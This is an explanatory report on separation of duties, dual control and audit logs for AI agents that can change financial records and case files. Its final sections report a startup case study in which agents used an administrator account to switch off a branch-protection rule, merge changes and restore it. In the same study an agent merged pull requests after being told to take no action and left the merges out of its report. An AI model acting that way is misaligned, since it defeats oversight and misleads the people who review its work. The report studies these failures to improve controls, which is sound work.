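# Separation of duties and dual control for AI agents that can change institutional records

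## The controls and what they assume about people

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no single party can both complete an improper change and conceal it. Accountants, who more often call it segregation of duties, combine it with a second person for sensitive acts, regular comparison of the books with outside sources, and logs that nobody can edit undetected. All of these controls were developed for human clerks. Organisations are now giving the same kind of write access to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, such as one that posts a ledger entry or edits a file.

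In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, an accounts payable agent receives an invoice by email. The software around the model sends it the invoice, along with the agent's standing instructions, stored memory and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to look up the supplier. The software does the lookup, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. The model then returns a request to post an entry for $4,200, and the software posts it. The loop stops when the model's output indicates that the task is complete, or when the software reaches its step limit.

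The harness is the software surrounding the model. It runs the agent, calls the tools and usually writes the log, which puts a great deal of trust in one component. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. An organisation can run hundreds of instances of the same model at once.

An institution's system of record is the database or file it treats as the authoritative account of a matter. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, somebody may catch it before acting on it, but an agent that gets an action wrong has already acted, as Jing points out in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). The amount of harm depends on the record.

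An institution makes payments based on its records. Posting an invoice twice leads to a second payment. If someone changes a supplier's bank account number on file, every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account, and each one looks ordinary. Dishonest changes also tend to come in pairs, one that moves the money and one that hides that it is missing.

A public register is different because strangers rely on it. A lender who searches the land register and finds no mortgage on a house will lend against it. If somebody had deleted an earlier mortgage from the register by mistake, two lenders now have a claim, and restoring the old entry may hurt the second lender, who did nothing wrong.

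Case files (benefits, medical, court, child welfare) are the hardest of the three to check because much of their content is somebody's account of an event. For example, a note that a claimant missed an interview can stop a payment, but there is no equivalent of a bank statement to check it against. The claimant may never see the note, and the next official may well copy it into the next summary.

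### Four duties and the controls around them

Accountants separate four duties: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording what happened, and reconciling the record with the facts. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, written for local governments in Washington State, gives an example that divides them among four employees who deal with a bank. Robert handles the cash customers bring in, while Michael, Angela and Beth have no access to customers' payments. Robert cannot adjust the ledger or move funds between accounts. If he could adjust the ledger, he could pocket a payment and write off the debt, and the books would still balance.

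GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Congress's audit office issues for federal agencies, lists nearly the same four duties, but with "reviewing" in place of the handbook's reconciliation. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the US deposit insurer's bank examination manual, is more concrete. It says a loan officer should do at most one of three things: make a loan, pay out the money, or accept the repayments.

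Dual control is a rule that a sensitive act takes effect only when two separate parties have each done their part. For example, two bank employees may each hold one key or half of a combination to the vault, so that neither can open it alone. FDIC examiners also expect certain data changes, such as those to a bank's master files, to need action from two authorised people before they take effect. Bankers call the party who prepares the change the maker and the party who must approve it the checker. When the maker is an agent, the checker's consent has to reach the system of record in a form the agent cannot produce itself. An approval grant, which is a permission issued outside the agent that names the exact change it covers, meets this requirement.

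Two-person integrity is stricter than dual control because nobody may ever be alone with the protected asset. Under dual control, two employees may open a vault together, and one may then leave the other inside with the reserve cash. The difference matters for agents because an agent with a standing database password can access the records alone at any time, even if policy requires approval for individual changes.

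Reconciliation means comparing a record with a separately kept one and explaining every difference. For example, a bank compares its ledger of deposits at another bank with that bank's statement. Reconciliation is useful only if the person doing it is independent, so FDIC guidance bars people who can sign official checks from reconciling the official check ledger, and people who originate transactions from reconciling those entries to the general ledger.

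An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones. Banks approximated this on paper long before computers. They number official checks in sequence, so a missing check leaves a gap, and the FDIC manual recommends that someone detached from the operation monitor the numbers. Numbering reveals a missing document but not an altered one. To detect alterations, a digital log can have checkpoints, which are short fingerprints of the log's state, each held by someone who does not run the log. If anyone later rewrites an entry, the log no longer matches the fingerprint.

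A checkpoint cannot help when an entry was false from the start or was never written. A second writer can help in these cases. This is a system outside the control of the agent and the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. For a bank's outgoing transfers, the receiving bank's records serve this purpose.

Some of these controls prevent a bad change, and others only detect it afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first and warns that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly the error is corrected. Monthly reconciliation was designed around the number of entries a human clerk can post in a month. An agent may post that many in a morning, so the same schedule leaves far more to undo.

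### From the vault to the computer

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, separation of privilege, is essentially dual control, since it is the principle that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle was relevant to computers. Their examples are the safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. An owner can separate the two keys and make "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for them, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the information.

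The paper's list of keyholders already includes programs, fifty years before anyone had to worry about two copies of a language model. The control depends on the keyholders being "distinct", a word the paper doesn't define.

At the time, most computers could not enforce the principle. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree. Ordinary file permissions could not express this rule. Enforcing it required a protected subsystem, a set of programs that has sole direct access to the data and that everyone else must go through. Only a few of the most advanced designs had tried to let users build such subsystems.

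David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of separation of duties directly into computer security. Their 1987 paper compared military security policy, which was mostly about secrecy, with the needs of businesses, which worry more about fraud and error in their records. In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change protected data only by running approved procedures. Each procedure must take the data from one valid state to another, as double-entry bookkeeping requires a matching credit for every debit. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and separation of duties is a constraint on that list. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Each procedure must also write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

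The paper got a quick response. By October of the same year four sponsoring bodies had convened a workshop on it at Bentley College in Massachusetts, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes the meeting as a foundation for defining a model of information integrity. (NIST is the US standards agency, then still the National Bureau of Standards.)

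The Clark–Wilson model gives a useful test of tool design for agents. A tool that can only post a balanced invoice entry is close to a Clark–Wilson procedure, while one that runs any database command the agent writes amounts to direct editing of the records. A division of duties designed around the first kind of tool will not work if the agent has the second.

The current American reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from 2020 in which each control has a code. Three of them cover most of the ground:

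- AC-5, separation of duties. An organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then sets up access rights to match. The accompanying discussion adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit function.
- AC-3(2), dual authorization. Chosen commands need the approval of two authorised individuals. To make collusion harder, organisations should consider rotating who does the approving, and they should weigh the delay where public safety needs an immediate response.
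- AU-9, protection of audit information. Nobody without authorisation may read, change or delete the logs or the logging tools, and the right people get an alert if somebody does. Optional additions include write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, storage under a different operating system, and dual authorization before anyone moves or deletes audit records.

When NIST last updated the catalogue, in August 2025, it left the text of all three alone.

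The catalogue's access rules apply to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which would include an agent. The dual authorization control, however, refers to two *individuals*. On a literal reading, two agents acting for the same employee do not meet it, because they are two processes but only one individual. AC-5 is looser, since its discussion allows functions to be divided among "different individuals or roles". Anyone can give two instances different roles, so an auditor who accepts roles as sufficient is accepting a much weaker safeguard.

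### What makes two clerks two

In the column *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Palacio, an IT analyst in a California county government, argues that the logic of financial controls carries over to agents, and that no AI system should be able to set its own objectives, approve its own actions or validate its own outputs. The rule is sound, but it depends on what counts as one system. If one instance of a model prepares entries and another instance of the same model approves them, the rule is broken if the two count as a single system. Accountants never had to settle this question, because their controls applied to people, and they could more or less take five things about people for granted.

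**The parties are distinct.** Two clerks have separate memories and logins. Under FDIC guidance, each bank teller also has a cash drawer that nobody else can use, because with a shared drawer no one can tell who is responsible for a shortage. The computing equivalent of a teller is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal, the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. They use the term "protection group" for a principal that several people may use.

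Two instances that log in through one service account are a protection group, or in banking terms a common drawer. They may also share a memory store, so that notes from the maker's work appear in the checker's context. Under least common mechanism, another of the 1975 principles, every shared part is a potential path for information between its users. Maker and checker surely need separate accounts to count as two, but it is unclear whether that is enough if the model, memory and operator are still the same.

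GAO accepts that an organisation with too few staff may be unable to segregate duties, and asks it to design alternative controls instead. An organisation that uses agents may be tempted to appear to solve the shortage by starting four instances, labelling them authoriser, custodian, recorder and reconciler, and drawing an organisation chart that shows the duties as segregated.

**Each party has its own interests and reputation.** A supervisor who signs a false voucher can lose their job and gain a lasting reputation for dishonesty. Banks use reputation to screen applicants by checking references and credit history. In the United States, a person convicted of a crime of dishonesty needs the FDIC's written consent to work at an insured bank.

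An AI instance has no career to protect and may stop existing when its task ends. The company that trained the model and the organisation that runs it have reputations to protect, but these are the same for the maker and the checker. Both instances probably work under instructions from the same operator, who wants the invoices cleared by Friday. What in the checker's setup would make it refuse a change when refusing is right but would delay the work?

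**Conspiracy is risky.** Two people acting together can defeat dual control, and GAO concedes that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent abuse for the same reason. This weakness is tolerable among people because conspiring is risky. One person has to approach a colleague, who may report it, and afterwards each knows enough to ruin the other. The prospect of detection and prosecution deters some who would otherwise try.

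Mandatory leave further raises the risk that a dishonest employee will be caught. The FDIC reasons that banks should keep every employee away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks because an embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate records and answer awkward questions. The benefit mostly disappears if nobody else does the employee's work during the absence.

Collusion means that two or more parties defeat a check by acting together. Agents can collude without being instructed to or intending to deceive. Two copies of one model, given the same facts, might settle on the same shortcut without communicating. They might also pass requests to each other for approval, a weakness Jing notes in the existing discussion of agents. A person barred from approving their own request has no copy of themselves to pass it to. If collusion is suspected, it is unclear what rotation or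 enforced leave would achieve when the replacement is another copy of the same model.

**They make different mistakes.** Most bad entries are errors, and a second reader catches many of them. The benefit depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. The chance that a wrong entry gets through is the chance that the maker errs, multiplied by the chance that the checker misses an error *of the kind this maker makes*:

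P(wrong entry posts) = P(maker errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the maker erred)

Suppose the maker gets one entry in 100 wrong, and the checker misses one wrong entry in ten. Then one entry in 1,000 goes through wrong, provided the checker's miss rate was measured on the maker's own errors. If the checker has the same blind spot as the maker and misses all of those errors, one entry in 100 still goes through wrong, and the second approval makes no difference. Mistakes that both make for this reason are called shared errors. Two people trained in the same office make some of them too. The question for two AI instances is how far their errors overlap, and whether a different prompt or a different model reduces the overlap enough to matter.

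**Nobody writes the records used to check their own work.** For example, the person who signs checks does not reconcile them. NIST's discussion of AU-9 warns that privileged computer users who are being audited may block the audit or modify its records. Tampering with paper records often leaves marks. Saltzer and Schroeder compare protection that relies on such marks to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in, but only by wrecking the cabinet. They rated this kind of protection poorly for computers because a clever attacker can undo damage done in software and erase any record of the tampering stored in the system.

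The evidence for a change made by an agent usually comes from the agents involved or the harness that runs them. The harness writes the log, and the same harness may serve both maker and checker. If it is faulty or compromised, both instances and the auditor may be relying on the same false account. The checker may also be reading a summary that the maker wrote and an attachment that the maker filed. An auditor therefore has to ask which of the documents behind an approval the maker could have written or altered, and whether there is any account of the change that neither the agents nor the harness could have written.

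## Deciding which duties to keep apart

A division of duties should start from the records, because a list of agents and their job titles leaves out the writes that nobody planned for. Whoever sets it up goes through five steps:

1. List the records that the agents can reach.
2. List every kind of write to each record.
3. Rank the writes by how much harm a wrong one does and how hard it is to undo.
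4. Mark the pairs of duties that would let one party make a false entry and also hide it.
5. Give each duty to an agent, a person or fixed software, meaning an ordinary program that applies the same written rule every time.

An imaginary city office has five agents. One maintains supplier details, one enters invoices, one prepares payments, one reconciles the bank account and one updates benefit case files. Together they make 10,000 writes a month, and the office counts 400 of those as sensitive.

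| Record | Writes a month | Sensitive writes among them | Can the office undo a wrong one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier file | 300 | 90 (new suppliers, changes of bank account) | Yes, until a payment goes out |
| Invoice ledger | 4,000 | 70 (invoices with no purchase order) | Usually, with a correcting entry |
| Payment file | 1,500 | 60 (releases of a payment run to the bank) | Rarely, since the money has left |
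| Bank reconciliation | 1,700 | 30 (write-offs and adjustments) | Yes, if somebody notices |
| Case files | 2,500 | 150 (entries that stop or cut a benefit) | The entry, yes, but not a month without rent money |

Each payment run holds 24 payments, so one release pays 24 bills.

The list of writes has to include corrections, deletions, backdated entries, bulk imports and anything else an agent could do through a general-purpose tool. It is easy to underestimate how much such a tool allows. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that somebody might want to control, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies which participants in three coding-agent products could cause each one. One product, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing but keeps the command shell, so it could still reach the same 537 outcomes as the full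 building mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell and reaches 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in that product's other modes. Similarly, an invoice agent with a read-only view of the supplier file could still change the file if it also had a tool that runs any database command.

Ranking the writes keeps the workload manageable. If a person needs six minutes to check a write properly, checking all 10,000 takes 1,000 hours a month, about six full-time jobs. Checking only the 400 sensitive ones takes 40 hours. Reversibility should probably count for at least as much in the ranking as the amount of money. A $90,000 invoice entered twice does no harm until a payment goes out, whereas a claimant who loses a $600 benefit by mistake may miss the rent before anyone corrects the file.

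### The table of incompatible duties

Two duties should be kept apart if one party holding both could make a false entry and keep everyone else from noticing. A dozen duties make 66 pairs, which two people who know the office can check in an afternoon. The pairs that matter for the city office are listed below.

| No party may both | and | because it could | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| change a supplier's bank account | release payments | send money to an account of its choice in a payment that looks ordinary | supplier agent proposes and a purchasing officer confirms; finance officer releases |
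| create a supplier | enter its invoices | bill the city for a firm that does not exist | supplier agent proposes and a purchasing officer confirms; invoice agent enters |
| enter an invoice | confirm that the goods arrived | make the city pay for nothing | invoice agent; the department that ordered |
| prepare payments | reconcile the bank account | mark its own wrong payment as explained | payment agent; reconciliation agent |
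| reconcile the bank account | post write-offs | make an awkward difference disappear | reconciliation agent; accountant |
| record a case event | stop a benefit because of it | cut off a claimant on a note nobody else has read | case agent; caseworker |
| set an agent's prompt, thresholds or permissions | approve or review its output | loosen a rule and then pass the result | IT staff; the officers above |
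| make any of these writes | administer the log | remove the trace | everyone above; an administrator outside finance |

Most of the table would have made sense to a bookkeeper a century ago, but the row on prompts and thresholds is newer, and it has the strongest support in current guidance. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises organisations to separate configuring an AI system from approving or reviewing its output. (COSO is a joint body of five American accounting and audit associations, and many companies build their financial controls on its 2013 framework.) In *Internal Controls Over Generative AI*, two consultants, Chaudhry and Saxena (2026), add that developing should be kept separate from deploying. A prompt engineer who can edit a live prompt can skip the test that a programmer's change would have to pass.

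*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) argues that the programs for preparing, approving and issuing a cheque should stay separate, and that no single programmer should be able to modify all three. Some people had argued that there was no point in separating these steps once a program made the decisions. For the city office, Sandhu's argument means that the same person should not write the prompts for the supplier agent, the payment agent and whatever checks them.

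Agents are useful for reading untidy documents, such as invoices and letters. Fixed software is better for rules that someone can write down exactly, for example that an invoice must match its purchase order, or that a change of bank account stays on hold until there is a confirmation. People should keep the acts that the office cannot reverse and those it cannot check against an outside record, which here means releasing payment runs and stopping benefits. *L3M* (2026), an agent design, divides duties in a similar way for software. In one of its patterns, one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs the program but cannot change it. Only a human can give final approval to what the system calls a recipe.

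### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation bars a party from ever holding both roles, while dynamic separation lets a party hold both but not use both on the same transaction.

Nash and Poland's 1990 conference paper, *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, explains the difference with a purchasing department. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. A static rule would keep each group to its own step, but in real offices an idle purchasing officer will help to enter invoices when there is a backlog. The officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself.

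The Clark–Wilson list of which user may run which program on which data can express both static and dynamic separation. The data hardly matter for static separation, so the list needs only job titles and programs. Dynamic separation needs the user, the program and the data, because whether an officer may run the verification program depends on the invoice.

Nash and Poland's way of enforcing this adds little overhead. Every invoice carries a label with one slot for each type of step. A slot holds the identity of the user who did that step, or a marker for "not yet done" or "not permitted". Before a step runs, the system checks that the user may perform that type of step, that the invoice allows it, and that the user's identity is not in any other slot. Sandhu reached much the same design by thinking about paper forms. A paper form carries its history in its signatures, whereas a database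 usually keeps the history in a separate audit trail, where it cannot block a prohibited step.

Static separation, which gives each instance the permissions of only one job, is the better default for agents that an office starts for one task and then discards. Dynamic separation is useful among people largely because someone who holds two roles can help with a backlog or cover a lunch break. An office with a backlog of invoices can start more invoice-entry instances instead, so it has little reason to let any of them hold two roles.

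However, the rule can fail if it counts each instance as a separate party. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri examine a common rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in one session. A user can obey it and still do the whole job alone by doing half in one role, logging out, and finishing in a new session in the other role. A discarded instance is much like a session, so if the office checks only that no *instance* holds two roles, the check will pass whatever the agents do. The slots on the invoice fail in the same way if they hold instance numbers, because each new instance gets a new number.

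The rule therefore has to attach to something that outlasts the instance. It should cover both the job's own account and whoever gave the instance its instructions. The office can check for conflicts when it starts an instance, because it knows the job and the invoice at that point. Nash and Poland describe an earlier design by Shockley that did this. Each active process lasted for a single transaction, and the system checked for conflicts before creating it.

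Static separation also fails when permissions change over time. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He never held both permissions at once, yet he can now pay for his own order. An office that turns its invoice agent into a payment agent mid-month creates the same problem. To prevent this, the office can finish or cancel the open items before the change, or keep a history of who acted on them, which amounts to adding the dynamic rule to the static one.

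### One payment from end to end

The following chain keeps to the division of duties in the table except at one point.

1. An email arrives in the name of Harbour Paving, a real supplier, with a new bank account number. The supplier agent updates the supplier file without waiting for the purchasing officer.
2. A week later the invoice agent enters a genuine Harbour invoice for $18,400. It matches a purchase order, and the roads department has confirmed the work.
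3. The payment agent adds the invoice to a run and takes the account number from the supplier file.
4. The finance officer compares the 24 amounts in the run with the invoices and releases it.
5. The bank pays. The reconciliation agent matches $18,400 on the statement with $18,400 in the ledger and closes the item.

Only the first write was false. The reconciliation was independent but still found nothing, because the amounts in the ledger and the bank record match. The office will learn of the fraud when Harbour asks about its missing money.

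The slots on the invoice don't help either, because they correctly show different parties for entry, preparation and release, and the false write is in another record. Sandhu noticed this gap and proposed a rule that spans records. A supervisor who created an account may not approve cheques on it, and the account carries the creator's name so that the system can check. In the city office, the supplier file would hold the names of whoever last changed and confirmed the bank details, and the payment software would bar them from releasing money to that supplier. This would stop an insider from changing or confirming the bank details and then releasing the payment. It would not have saved Harbour's $18,400, because the supplier agent and the finance officer were already different parties. An outsider deceived the agent, and the officer looked only at amounts.

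Two changes would probably have caught it. Fixed software could hold every change of bank account until the purchasing officer has phoned the supplier on a number that was on file before the email came. It could also show the finance officer which payments in a run are going to an account that has changed since the supplier was last paid.

Following the chain also shows what evidence to keep. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) argues that accountability for agents has to cover the whole chain of delegated decisions, from the original mandate to the reconciliation. It divides the evidence into what existed before the action and what came after. The bank's receipt proves that Harbour's invoice led to a payment, but only the email and a note of the phone call could show whether anybody had the authority to change the account.

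### Duties that an orchestrator or a shared account joins

Suppose the office now adds an orchestrating agent, which splits a goal such as "clear the backlog by Friday" into tasks and assigns them to the other five agents. It has no write permissions, so it passes an access review. But it can instruct the supplier agent to propose a firm, the invoice agent to enter a bill from that firm, and the payment agent to include that bill in a payment run. If the others comply, the orchestrator holds all of those duties in practice.

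It is sensible to treat a directing party as holding every permission of the parties it directs, and then to recheck the table. Only a person or a piece of fixed software that the orchestrator cannot instruct counts as a break between duties. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses separate maps to show who can send messages to whom, who can authorise an act and who can carry it out. In its reimbursement example, an agent can pass on a claim that somebody approved a payment without having the right to sign the approval or trigger the payment. The city's orchestrator should appear only on the message map.

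A shared service account combines duties more directly. If all five agents log in to the ledger through one account, that account needs the permissions for all five jobs, so each agent has the access to do any of them. The table of duties then describes only what the agents are prompted to do.

Adding agents does not by itself add separation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank where a case handler can pay clients directly. A second case handler with the same access is just another party who can pay alone. The duties are separated only when a payment needs both a case handler and a payment reviewer. In the coding product Codex, child agents had the same level of authority as the agent that started them. In Codex's modes that ask for approval, 279 of the 597 reachable outcomes needed two participants. With full access switched on, 599 outcomes were reachable and none needed two.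 An auditor should therefore look at the mode an agent runs in as well as its list of permissions. Counting required participants has a limit, as Harbour's case shows, because it includes everyone who must take part, whether or not they look at the right thing.

In Li and colleagues' general test, a policy names the *n* permissions that a task needs and a number *k*, and it holds if no group of fewer than *k* parties has all *n* between them. In their example, a company wants ordering goods, receiving them, checking the invoice and paying to require at least three people. No one person can both order and pay, but Alice can receive and pay, and Bob can order and check invoices, so the two of them can do the whole task and the policy fails. Testing every group becomes very slow in a large organisation when *k* is large. When *k* is 2, a script only has to check one party at a time. An office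 with a dozen accounts can test any policy, provided it first counts the permissions of the agents the orchestrator directs as the orchestrator's own.

### Current guidance on agent workflows

COSO treats orchestration as one of eight types of AI use and warns that it can create "hidden SoD conflicts" (SoD is segregation of duties). It advises writing out a matrix of duties, simulating changes to work routing before they go live, requiring several people to approve those changes, and auditing where the work actually went. COSO does not repeat the ordinary rules for separating duties in accounting systems, which it says remain necessary, so an office that adopted only the AI guidance would miss most of what is in the table above.

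In one of COSO's examples, a reconciliation agent posts automatically when its confidence in a match passes a validated threshold, and anything else goes to a person. This is reasonable if "posts" means recording that two items match. But if the agent can also post adjusting entries, it is both keeping the books and checking them.

The accounting firms go further than COSO on workflows, but they offer practitioner opinion without measurements. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that an orchestrated workflow can merge separate roles into one process, and that a shared model makes this worse because one flaw can affect every agent. It also says that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. KPMG suggests that managers ask whether they looked for conflicts before deployment and whether the orchestrator may choose which model each agent uses. An orchestrator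 that can make this choice could undo a decision to give the maker and checker different models.

*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, PwC, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose agents ran across four business systems. Every agent passed its access review. After nine months, internal auditors found 87 cases in which the company had paid more in sales commission than it earned on the deal, because the agents booked revenue and raised commissions before outside contractors' costs were fully visible. Acciarri and Sullivan conclude that companies should assess separation of duties across the full transaction chain.

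The advice is good, but the story only partly supports it. The company did not compare revenue, cost and commission for each deal, and splitting the duties among more agents would not have added that check. Nobody in the story made a false entry and hid it. Tracing a chain can reveal missing checks as well as conflicting duties, which need different fixes.

### When to divide less

Every division of duties adds a handoff where work waits. If each handoff takes half a working day, a supplier change that needs three takes a day and a half. Controls also block legitimate work. Jing tested a set-up that put planning, approval, execution and audit in separate hands, and it wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the benchmark had only 54 normal operations and none were bookkeeping. At that rate, if all of the city office's 400 sensitive writes each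 month were legitimate, about 44 would be wrongly refused, or two every working day. If the office put all 10,000 writes through the same controls, the number would be around 1,100.

People get round controls that stop them working. Nash and Poland give the example of the lunch hour, when the only authorised person present has already handled the item and somebody borrows a password. They propose letting a second person redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, like crossing out a signature and signing again, so that the first person can do the later step. With agents, the likely equivalent of a borrowed password is a service account with broader permissions that somebody sets up to clear a backlog and never removes. Sandhu also warns that requiring a different person for every entry on a long-lived account would paralyse an organisation with a few dozen clerks and hundreds of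 entries.

It often makes sense to separate duties only at the step that is hardest to undo. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, with several thousand in use at the time, that produced authentication codes for payment instructions. Clerks typed in the details without logging in. Two officers from different teams then had to approve each instruction or batch, and they were responsible for the clerks' accuracy. Auditors widely accepted the device. Concentrating the controls on approval is sound for agents too, but anonymous data entry would be a poor idea because the office needs to trace errors to their source.

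A small office may not have enough people even for that. It should consider a compensating check (a later review by someone outside the process) when the alternative is a second agent that answers to the same person as the first. The check is good enough if the office can still undo the write at the time of the review and the reviewer gets an outside record directly from its source. In a town hall with three staff, one clerk might run all the agents while a council member receives the statements straight from the bank and redoes the reconciliation. Under COSO's definition, management is not relying on the AI for a control if a person redoes all or a sample of the matches and documents the review.

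Checking a random sample is more likely to reveal a repeated error than a single one. If 1% of invoice entries are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong entry, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If exactly one of 4,000 entries is fraudulent, a sample of 50 has a 1.25% chance of including it. A compensating check is therefore a reasonable substitute for dividing routine invoice entry, but a poor substitute for having a second person involved in bank account changes, payment releases and decisions to stop a benefit. Even a small office should keep a second person for those. An office a tenth of the city's size would have nine changes to suppliers' bank accounts a month, which someone can confirm by phone in an hour or two.

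## Giving agents their own identities and credentials

Software usually enforces a two-party rule by comparing account names. The city's payment software, for example, compares the names in the slots on an invoice and lets the payment through if they differ.

Account names don't show whether a person or an agent made a decision, or whether different people control two accounts. This weakens a check that only requires different accounts to enter and release a payment. If a finance officer is behind on payment runs and lets an agent release them under her login, the invoice agent's account enters the bill and her account releases it, so the check passes although no person has looked at the run. The check also passes if one person controls both accounts, perhaps because an IT administrator created a spare login to test the approval screen and never deleted it.

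The best data on this come from programming, where the tools record and timestamp every step. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a proposed change is called a pull request. It follows a maker and checker arrangement in which somebody opens the request, somebody else approves it, and somebody merges the change into the code.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) studied 29,585 pull requests, most of them from mid-2025, in public projects that used AI coding tools. Automated accounts carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. A person had reviewed the change beforehand in 33 of these. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the logs could not show whether a person had set up an automatic merge or an agent had decided to merge on its own.

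Agents therefore seemed to have almost no authority over what went into the code. But Chung and Hassan identified agents by GitHub's "bot" label and by words such as "copilot" in the account name, so an agent working through a person's account would have counted as that person.

### Approvals at a fintech startup

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a company where agents worked that way. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a firm protects its customers' data. To show that it controlled changes to its code, it relied on a rule on its main branch, the authoritative copy of the code. A change could enter only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required automated test had passed.

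Three people worked on the code. One of them, Manji, ran many instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. One instance kept the list of work and ran the merges, while another reviewed colleagues' changes and submitted approvals. None of the instances had its own GitHub account. They all used Manji's, which also had permission to change the rule.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji attributes 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly every pull request. GitHub's records showed which account performed each act, and about 2,240 saved agent transcripts, nearly all from 14 September onward, showed which acts an agent had performed. Manji searched the transcripts for commands that approve or merge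 pull requests and matched each command to an event on GitHub. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

GitHub was supposed to enforce the rule, but Manji also recomputed from the raw records whether each merge had met it:

1. Find the last version of the change before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that exact version, from an account other than the author's, with a time earlier than the merge. It has to be that reviewer's latest verdict, and an approval that GitHub later dismissed does not count.
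3. Fetch every run of the required test on that version that started before the merge, and take the latest. It has to have finished successfully before the merge.
4. Pass the merge only if both the approval and the test qualify. Otherwise, record the reason.

This check took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run it on a schedule. If enforcement is working, every merge into a protected branch should pass. A failure means that somebody had switched enforcement off, the change took an unprotected route, or a tool misreported a test. The results below leave out 63 routine bot updates.

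| Period | Merges | Valid approval | Passing test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

In the setup period, the missing item was nearly always the approval, because administrators could merge without one. The six failures after 3 October were on working branches that the rule did not cover. An agent merged seven linked changes there in 58 seconds, before the tests on six of them had started.

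All 263 merges into the main branch in the enforced period passed. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from the account of Manji, the technical lead, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted all of those approvals. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change itself also carried a marker of work by a colleague's agent. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

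The number of merges that no person judged could be well below 71 or above it. Manji made some of those 71 decisions and had an agent pass them on, left others to agents, and kept no record of which were which. The other 192 merges have an engineer's approval, but it is uncertain whether an engineer judged each one, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, after which the engineer checked the findings and decided.

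### When agents can switch the rule off

Because the agents used an administrator's account, they could also suspend the rule. On 25 September one instance extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another instance lifted it, merged nine pull requests with the help of its subagents, and restored it. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and put the setting back ten seconds later. From 30 September a script removed enforcement before each merge and restored it right after.

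These acts account for most of the 18 failures in the transition period. Somebody approved 14 of those merges afterwards, and four were never approved. The agents may not have been defying anyone, because the company had recorded an emergency change that covered all but one of the merges into protected branches. The problem is that the same login could approve a change, merge it and turn off the rule that governed both, each with one command.

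While enforcement was off, the merge script was the only check left. On 1 October it read a summary status instead of the required test and wrongly recorded four merges as having passed. The test had failed for three of them, and no test run had started before the fourth was merged.

Written instructions did not stop the agents either. In August an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research, report back and take no action. The agent's report did not mention the merges, so Manji found out about them from a routine query. Between 21 September and 8 October the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Three had a technical mechanism behind them and seven had a partial one. The other 35 existed only as text, which a later instance of an agent would see only if somebody gave it the file.

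The study covers only one company with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with an AI's help. A model also helped classify the 45 corrections, and no second person checked the result. The history of rule changes comes from the transcripts and from a change log that agents helped write, because GitHub's audit log was not available on the company's plan. The 27% is therefore no guide to the rate elsewhere. But one case is enough to show that a log can meet every requirement of a two-person rule without being evidence that two people made the decision.

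### An identity for each agent

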